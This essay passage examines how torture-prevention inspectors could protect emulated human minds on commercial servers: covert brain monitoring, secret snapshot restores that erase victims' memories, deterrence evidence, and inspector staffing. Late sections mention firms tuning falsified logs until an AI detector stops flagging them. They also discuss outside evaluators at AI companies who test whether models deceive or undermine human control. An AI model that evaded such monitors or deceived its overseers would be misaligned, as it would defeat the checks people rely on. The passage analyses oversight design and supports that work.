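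Visitors can use the argument without being certain of it. If it is sound, they can identify residents who need help by looking for human markers of suffering. If it is mistaken because the residents feel nothing, some inspections will be wasted. It would be more dangerous if emulated people suffered in ways that leave no human marker, because visitors would then be wrongly reassured.

The argument is also weakest for the people whom a bad host has altered most, because it applies to minds that function like ordinary human minds. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that it fails if someone simply removes the part of an emulation that produces pain, and many other edits would have the same effect. An edited resident whose brain shows no marker of suffering may be content, or may suffer in a way that no human brain does. The visitors should therefore give less weight to a reassuring scan if the log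 shows extensive editing.

Visitors should also be wary of the last part of the strategy. Saad and Bradley designed it for people who create digital minds, and they left the autonomy of those minds for later work. If a host automatically prevented an adult from feeling grief, that person would lose something important, even if the host meant well. Visitors could recommend that the firm stop tormenting people, but not that it make them unable to feel sad.

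### The wrong of reading a mind

Monitoring every emulated person's brain could itself be mistreatment. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, made by a company that wants to be sure she is safe before it sells her labour. The company constantly watches her thoughts and behaviour, usually without telling her. Bradley and Saad count this as one of ten wrongs the company commits against her, and compare her to a citizen of an extreme totalitarian state. They add that she might agree to the monitoring if asked, but that her agreement would mean little if earlier deception and brainwashing had produced it.

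Their two papers are in some tension. *Access, Monitor, Prevent* relies on tracking the states of a digital mind, while Emma's story shows what it would be like to be that mind. The visitors have a better motive than Emma's makers, but they can't rely on that alone. Melzer lists constant surveillance as an attack on dignity and maintains that a supposedly benevolent purpose does not by itself justify coercion. A resident might reasonably prefer a small risk of abuse to the certainty that strangers will read her thoughts.

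Reading residents' minds only with their consent would protect privacy, but it would leave out some of the people most in need of protection. The host could threaten residents who agreed to a scan, or edit them so that they refused. Visitors could partly make up for this without reading anyone's mind by asking every resident for consent in private and comparing refusal rates across hosts. If 5% of residents refuse at most firms and 90% refuse at one, that is a reason to look more closely at that firm.

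For residents who agree, the visitors could limit the intrusion by running a detector on their own machines inside the building. It would report only whether a resident had shown signs of severe distress since the last visit, then delete the underlying data. Even a yes or no might expose a bereavement that the resident had told nobody about, so the visitors should give her the answer first and let her decide whether to discuss it.

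The hardest case is someone who can't answer, perhaps because the host has disconnected the part of the emulation that produces speech. The visitors could argue for scanning this person without consent, as a doctor may examine an unconscious patient. But the host can restore the person's speech by reconnecting that part, so the visitors should insist on that before they try to scan.

### What the person can say

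In an interview, visitors can learn things that no scan could show, such as what a particular threat meant to a resident, and the resident can decide what to reveal. But hosts can coach witnesses beforehand and punish them afterwards, or might arrange for the visitors to talk to something other than the resident they intended to interview.

If the firm doesn't want one resident to be heard, it could train a language model on her letters and present it to the visitors in her place. A question about a childhood memory that the letters leave out, as in the example from Zanichelli and colleagues, might expose the model. But human beings also misremember their childhoods, so the visitors would need a relative or an old record to check the answer against. Starting the interview from her snapshot on the visitors' own machines would be more reliable.

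Her account is also limited by what she knows. She may not know that the firm has run copies of her, and if it has edited her memory, she may sincerely describe a life she didn't have. Calm behaviour doesn't prove that she is well either, since people often hide their suffering. The visitors should treat an allegation as a strong reason to investigate, and they shouldn't stop investigating just because an interview was cheerful.

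### A victim who remembers nothing

Suppose that at 2:00 one morning the firm saves a snapshot of a resident, and an employee then interrogates her for half an hour, which she experiences as about three weeks. He keeps her in darkness, threatens her and refuses to let her sleep. He gets the password he wants. At 2:30, the firm deletes the running instance and restarts her from the snapshot.

If an emulated person's brain has been returned to exactly the state it was in before her interrogation, she will truthfully tell the visitors that nobody has ever hurt her, and a detector will find no trace of fear. She will also have none of the swellings or abrasions that, according to Melzer, a forensic expert can often detect on a human body for days or weeks, even when the torturers took care to leave no visible marks.

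She does have a three-week gap in her life, and her friends on the same servers will remember that she didn't answer their letters during it. If the firm tells her that it paused her for maintenance, she has no way to check. She may later find that somebody knows a password she never told anyone, but she could easily blame some other kind of break-in.

An accurate log would show the snapshot, the darkness, the deletion and the restart. If the log falsely showed a pause instead, the visitors could compare it with the activity of the chips, because a paused person needs no computation. They could also compare it with a count of the steps by which the emulation moves forward in time. If the chips computed three more weeks of her life than she has lived through, and no other instance accounts for the difference, then somebody lived through those weeks and is no longer there. This would show that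 the explanation in the log was false, but not what happened to her.

The stored files might contain anything from no trace of the interrogated instance to a complete copy that could serve as a witness. If the firm never saved the instance, nothing of it remains. If the firm saved it and later deleted the file, some or all of the data may remain until new data overwrites it. The employee's notes might also survive, since he presumably wrote the password down.

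The firm might have kept a snapshot from the middle of the interrogation, in case it had more questions. The visitors could learn a great deal by starting it, but the woman who woke up would believe she was still in the dark with her interrogator. Nobody can ask her permission in advance, and the restored resident can't give it for her because she didn't live through those weeks. The visitors should at least seal the file so that the firm can't run it again. If they ever start it, it should be to give her a life elsewhere, not merely to hear her evidence.

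The interrogation might not stand out even in a complete log, because a firm can have ordinary commercial reasons to rewind people. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers regularly restore her to earlier states in which she works better. For office tasks, she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. If the firm did the same, the restoration that followed three weeks of torture might be one of thousands logged that day.

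This gives the visitors something to recommend even if they never find the victim. The firm should restore people only with consent given beforehand and in private, except after a genuine failure, and should tell them how much time they have lost. It should also keep the state it replaced for a fixed period, sealed so that no one can run it without the visitors' approval. At one to three petabytes each, these states would be expensive to store, which would give the firm another reason to restore people less often.

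A technical safeguard could prevent many secret restorations. *Secure homes for digital people* describes a tamper-resistant chip that numbers and signs everything the host sends to a person. The person's sealed software accepts an input only if its number follows the last one received. If the firm restored the resident from a two o'clock snapshot, her software might need message 5,001 when the chip had already reached 8,000, and she would not run. The firm would need an approved procedure for restarting people after a power cut, and somebody would have to check that the chip was intact. The firm could still secretly restore people from snapshots taken before it installed the safeguard, so the visitors should ask for a list of those first.

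## Whether visits reduce torture and who could inspect servers

An inspection that misses a deleted victim could still do some good if the prospect of visits stops the host from torturing others. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley looked for this deterrent effect on human jailers in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), the first systematic study of the question. Gautier's Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) commissioned it.

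### Torture in 16 countries

The study covered 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. Torturers work in secret, so the researchers first had to find a way to measure how much torture there had been. According to a post on the legal blog International Law Observer, Carver and Handley rejected the existing indices because they showed too many rises and falls that had not happened. They devised their own score, which combines the frequency, geographic spread and severity of torture, according to Petersen's *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*. The researchers checked annual human rights reports against other documents and interviews.

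Carver and Handley scored preventive measures in four groups: safeguards in detention, the investigation and prosecution of torturers, monitoring bodies, and complaints bodies. They gave each group marks for the law and for what officials did in practice, then calculated how closely the marks tracked the torture score.

Detention practice had the strongest link with less torture. The most important safeguards were those officials applied from the first moments of custody, such as telling the family and letting in a lawyer. Monitoring and prosecution also helped, but less than these safeguards, according to International Law Observer. Complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, which fits Gautier's view that complaints move too slowly to protect a prisoner. They may still give victims a remedy.

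APT's *Does torture prevention work?* reports that torture fell in all 16 countries it covers, and credits unannounced visits with making places of detention more transparent. It also found a wide gap between law and practice, and good laws did little for prisoners if the police ignored them.

### Reasons for caution

The study provides little evidence about the Optional Protocol itself. APT acknowledges that it did not set out to evaluate the treaty's visiting bodies, and that only two of the 16 countries had a working national mechanism, and only for part of the period. Other organisations therefore did most of the monitoring in the study, and they may have had weaker powers or better staff.

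A correlation also doesn't show that monitoring caused the decline. A government that is giving up torture for other reasons, perhaps because a dictatorship has fallen, may admit monitors at the same time. Since torture fell in every country studied, some common cause could account for part of the change. The researchers also used similar methods to rate torture and prevention, so someone who thought well of a country could have marked it generously on both. But monitors uncover torture that would otherwise stay hidden, which would make them look less effective than they are.

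Petersen mainly criticises Carver and Handley for not analysing how the preventive measures affect one another. If visitors persuade a police force to call a lawyer for every suspect, and torture then declines, Carver and Handley would attribute the decline to the lawyers. The modest effect they found for monitoring could therefore leave out much of what visits achieve by improving safeguards.

The study's torture score excludes ill-treatment that falls short of torture, yet the APT cites the study as evidence that prevention reduces both. The omission matters for emulated people because a host could make their lives miserable without affecting the score.

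Visits could do harm by making a bad institution look respectable. A government can point to its inspectors when critics complain, especially if the inspectors' findings are confidential. The danger would be greater with a commercial host because, unlike prisoners, people considering a brain scan could choose their host, and they might well choose one that advertises regular visits from the United Nations. The visiting body could reduce this danger by forbidding hosts to use its name in advertising and by publishing how many residents it had examined.

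Outside scrutiny probably protects human detainees to some extent, but the evidence doesn't show how large the effect is, and it gives no reason to expect that visits could replace daily safeguards.

### Which benefits would carry over to servers

Visits might reduce torture by deterring guards, breaking prisoners' isolation, improving procedures, or changing officials' minds. Some of these effects would carry over to a server better than others.

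Deterrence depends on what the host's staff expect to happen to them. They are human and worry about losing their jobs next month, so a visit then may deter them even if the residents experience the wait as 82 years. An employee who fears a random check might well stop tormenting 100 residents, but he has much less to fear if he torments only one and then deletes her. Visits would therefore deter widespread mistreatment much better than isolated cases.

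A visitor also breaks a prisoner's isolation and shows the prisoner and the guards that someone outside knows the prisoner exists. An hour's conversation once a year would do little of this for an emulated person who lives 1,000 years between visits and may doubt that the visitor is genuine. A permanent right to exchange messages with people on other hosts would work better. Visitors could then use their time to find out whose messages the host was blocking.

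Better procedures are the benefit most likely to survive. A prison governor who agrees to call a lawyer for every new arrival still has to get the guards on the night shift to do it. A host could write the same rule into its software, which would apply it to all 10,000 residents at once. This could close much of the gap that Carver and Handley found between law and practice. The early safeguards they found most effective have plausible equivalents:

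- *Telling the family*: the software notifies a person the resident has chosen, on another host, whenever the firm starts, copies, pauses or edits an instance.
- *Access to a lawyer*: a representative who runs at the resident's speed answers at once. A human lawyer who arrived within an hour would be six weeks late.
- *Access to a doctor*: an engineer from outside the firm examines each edit before it takes effect, or straight afterwards in an emergency.

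A host could evade all of these by running people on modified software, so visitors would still have to check which software was running and look for instances that had never triggered a notice. But checking that a safeguard works is more realistic than catching a torturer in the act, and if the results from human detention carry over, it would also do more good.

The difference in speed would weaken persuasion most, because confidential discussions with a government or a firm's directors take place in ordinary human time. If they took six months to accept a recommendation, the residents would experience a 500-year wait. The discussions might improve life for everyone who came later, but the people the visitors had met would need interim protection, such as a transfer or an immediate stop to edits.

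### Four visits in a year

In 2025, the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture visited Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, four of the eight countries it had planned to visit. According to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report*, its members went to more than 100 places and held over 550 interviews with more than 900 people. In 2024, they visited more than 170 places. At the 2025 rate, a full year of interviewing only the firm's residents would reach about 9% of them, once each.

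At four visits a year, each of the 96 member states would receive a visit every 24 years on average, and that visit might not include the firm's building.

The cash shortage that halved the programme also kept the Subcommittee's chair from attending the meeting where its vice-chair presented these figures. Scoop reported the plan for 2026, which had six visits, including three postponed from 2025. The Subcommittee had to save money elsewhere to pay for one of these visits, to Mexico.

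The Optional Protocol's Special Fund, which supports prevention work in member states, awarded a little over $400,000 to 16 projects in 15 states. That would have bought fewer than 16 H100 chips, and holding one emulated person in memory would take at least 12,500. The firm would have to pay for the inspectors' equipment, or all hosts would have to pay through a levy. A levy is safer, provided hosts can't withhold it from inspectors who annoy them.

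The Subcommittee also nearly ran short of members. The terms of 13 of the 25 end on 31 December 2026. In July, *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* (2026), a page by GQUAL Campaign, which campaigns for women's representation in international bodies, reported that states had nominated only six candidates, four of them sitting members, though the page later refers to eight. None of the eight was a woman from Africa or Latin America, although all the women members from those regions were about to leave.

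More candidates seem to have come forward before the vote in Geneva on 1 October. BlackSeaNews' *Україна вперше в історії отримала місце у підкомітеті ООН із запобігання катуванням* reports that the criminologist Anton Symkovych won Ukraine's first seat on the Subcommittee "despite serious competition". Sanaa Hamzeh of Lebanon won another seat, according to National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon's *Sanaa Hamzeh Elected to UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2026). Both will serve from 2027 to 2030.

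#### The national mechanisms

National mechanisms go on visiting when the Subcommittee can't afford to, so they would do most of the server inspections too. There were five new ones in 2025, in Australia, Benin, Madagascar, Nigeria and South Africa. But many states give the job to a human rights institution that already has a broad mandate, and the Subcommittee is concerned that these institutions struggle to fit in preventive visits. In March 2026, the Subcommittee asked governments to make their mechanisms genuinely independent and to fund them adequately, according to National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon's *UN Subcommittee calls for independent, properly funded and effective national mechanisms* (2026).

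An institution that struggles to visit its country's police stations is unlikely to hire people who understand emulation software. A country with many separate inspectorates, such as the United Kingdom with its 21, could add one that specialises in hosts. Small countries might share a team of engineers, though each country's mechanism would have to remain responsible for its own findings.

### Engineers among the inspectors

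Article 18 of the treaty obliges states to ensure that the experts of their national mechanisms have "the required capabilities and professional knowledge". The treaty doesn't require every inspector to be a lawyer or a doctor, and the expertise needed depends on the place being inspected. A mechanism that inspects psychiatric hospitals needs someone who understands medication, and one that inspects the firm needs someone who can tell whether a command labelled "repair" fixed a fault or erased a memory.

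The Subcommittee could bring engineers on visits under Article 13, which lets its members be accompanied by experts with experience in the fields that the treaty covers. An engineer who knows how a host controls its residents has as good a claim to qualify as a prison doctor, though experience with unrelated software, such as payroll systems, is unlikely to be enough. States, the UN human rights office and the UN's crime prevention centre propose names for the roster of experts, and each state may propose no more than five of its own. A few countries with large computing industries might supply most of the engineers.

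At first, almost everyone who understood the firm's software would have worked for the firm, for one of its competitors or for a laboratory they funded. Prison inspectorates have a similar problem with former governors, who know where to look but may be too forgiving of their old colleagues. A waiting period of several years before engineers could inspect a former employer would help, but their knowledge would then be several years out of date in a field that might be changing quickly. Teams could pair a recent employee of another firm with someone who had never worked for a host.

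Inspection teams would need more than technical skill, because someone who can read the logs may be very bad at talking to a person who has spent ten years in darkness. Interviewers would still need experience with trauma, and they would have to learn new habits, such as never assuming that a calm resident remembers everything.

### Inspectors who live at the residents' speed

Emulated persons might make better inspectors than human beings in some respects. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated inspector could spend six weeks with the residents while an hour passed outside. She would not need to slow anyone down for an interview, and she might recognise signs of mistreatment that a human visitor would overlook, such as small gaps in the residents' daily routine that suggested frequent pauses.

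Article 18 does not require the staff of a national mechanism to have human bodies. It does require states to strive for adequate representation of ethnic and minority groups, and the reasons for that rule also apply to emulated people. Joining the Subcommittee would be harder for an emulated person, because states nominate their own nationals and she would need a government that recognised her as a citizen.

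The inspector could also copy herself. If 300 instances of her divided the 10,000 residents among them, each would conduct about 33 interviews of an hour each. These would fit in a five-day working week of subjective time, which would take about seven minutes of clock time. The visiting body could then interview every resident instead of a sample.

But 300 instances of one inspector would share her weaknesses, such as a tendency to believe fluent liars. Thirty different inspectors with ten instances each would be less likely to all make the same mistake. The mechanism would also have to keep all the instances running afterwards, or arrange for someone else to, because creating hundreds of emulated people for a week's work and then deleting them would contradict its purpose of protecting such people.

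An emulated inspector's own safety is a more serious problem. If she ran on the firm's machines, the firm could read her notes from her memory, edit her until she found nothing wrong, or restore her from a copy made the morning before the visit. She would therefore have to run on hardware that the visiting body controlled, with only messages passing between her and the residents. She would also need the right to move to another host if she no longer wanted the job.

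#### AI systems as assistants

An AI system that doesn't emulate anyone's brain would not be a "person" in the sense assumed for emulated people, so it could not be one of the two members who must conduct each Subcommittee visit. It could still be a tool for reading logs that are too long for any human team.

The firm could prepare for an AI reader more easily than for a human one. If it obtained the same system, it could rewrite a false log thousands of times until the system no longer flagged it. The visiting body should therefore keep its version of the system secret and change it often. Its staff should also read a random sample of the records the system cleared, because otherwise nobody would know what the system was missing.

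The system might also be unreliable even if the firm did not interfere with it. AI developers still check whether their own models are honest. Staff of the nonprofit research lab Transluce began work at OpenAI in December 2026 to review how well the company's tests detect deception and manipulation by its models. If inspectors used a similar model to decide whom to interview, they would need tests of that model too.

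### What the evaluators at AI companies may see and publish

Transluce's staff are among several groups of outsiders who now work inside AI companies. They face some of the practical difficulties that resident inspectors at the firm would face, because they examine a company's computing on its premises, with equipment and information it supplies. Their work is not a precedent for torture prevention, however, because the developers of the software they study do not treat it as a detainee.

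In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with pilot projects for four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares three of these arrangements with a visit by the Subcommittee.

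| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Subcommittee visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Company's commitment | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Treaty |
| Scope | Employee-like access to internal tools | Whether models undermine human control, over four months | Internal tests of model behaviour, over six weeks | Any part of the place |
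| Publication | Company can require some redactions | Company can request redactions; rules limit use of staff's remarks | Company can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Confidential unless the government asks for publication or publishes part |

#### Independence

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing, provides the devices and must approve each team member. Transluce describes these terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

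Inspectors need more than financial independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

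An evaluator with such ties can still disagree with the company, contrary to the charge that it will only repeat what the company wants to hear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, which matters more for emulated people. A host could end a voluntary arrangement the day inspectors found a victim, whereas a licence could make inspectors' presence a condition of running any emulated person.

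#### Scope

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics found the result much narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

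Visitors under the Optional Protocol choose whom to interview. If a firm hosting emulated persons made that choice instead, it could keep inspectors from meeting the few engineers who knew about a hidden instance. A narrow scope would be just as dangerous. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four precise questions, which suits a team of six with four months, but a firm that knew the inspectors' questions in advance could mistreat people in ways that none of the questions covered.

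#### The right to publish

The AI evaluators METR and Transluce have more freedom to publish than the Subcommittee. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had presented 95 reports to governments, and 58 of them were public. METR and Transluce don't need a government's permission to publish, and the main limits on them are on what they may include.

Those limits can still keep a lot out of what reviewers publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November review, and most of the evidence inside an AI company is non-public. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

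Apollo Research's agreement has a more troubling rule. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which the team can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say that it refused. This rule may prevent honest misunderstandings about complicated software. In a torture inspection, however, it would let the host suppress an engineer's account of a deleted victim when no other evidence survived.

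METR's right to disclose redactions would be worth copying in a law on emulated persons. The firm could remove a trade secret from a published report, but readers would learn that something was missing and how much the conclusions depended on it. Information about the residents' private lives needs a different rule, because the residents, not the firm, should decide whether the public may read about what happened to them.
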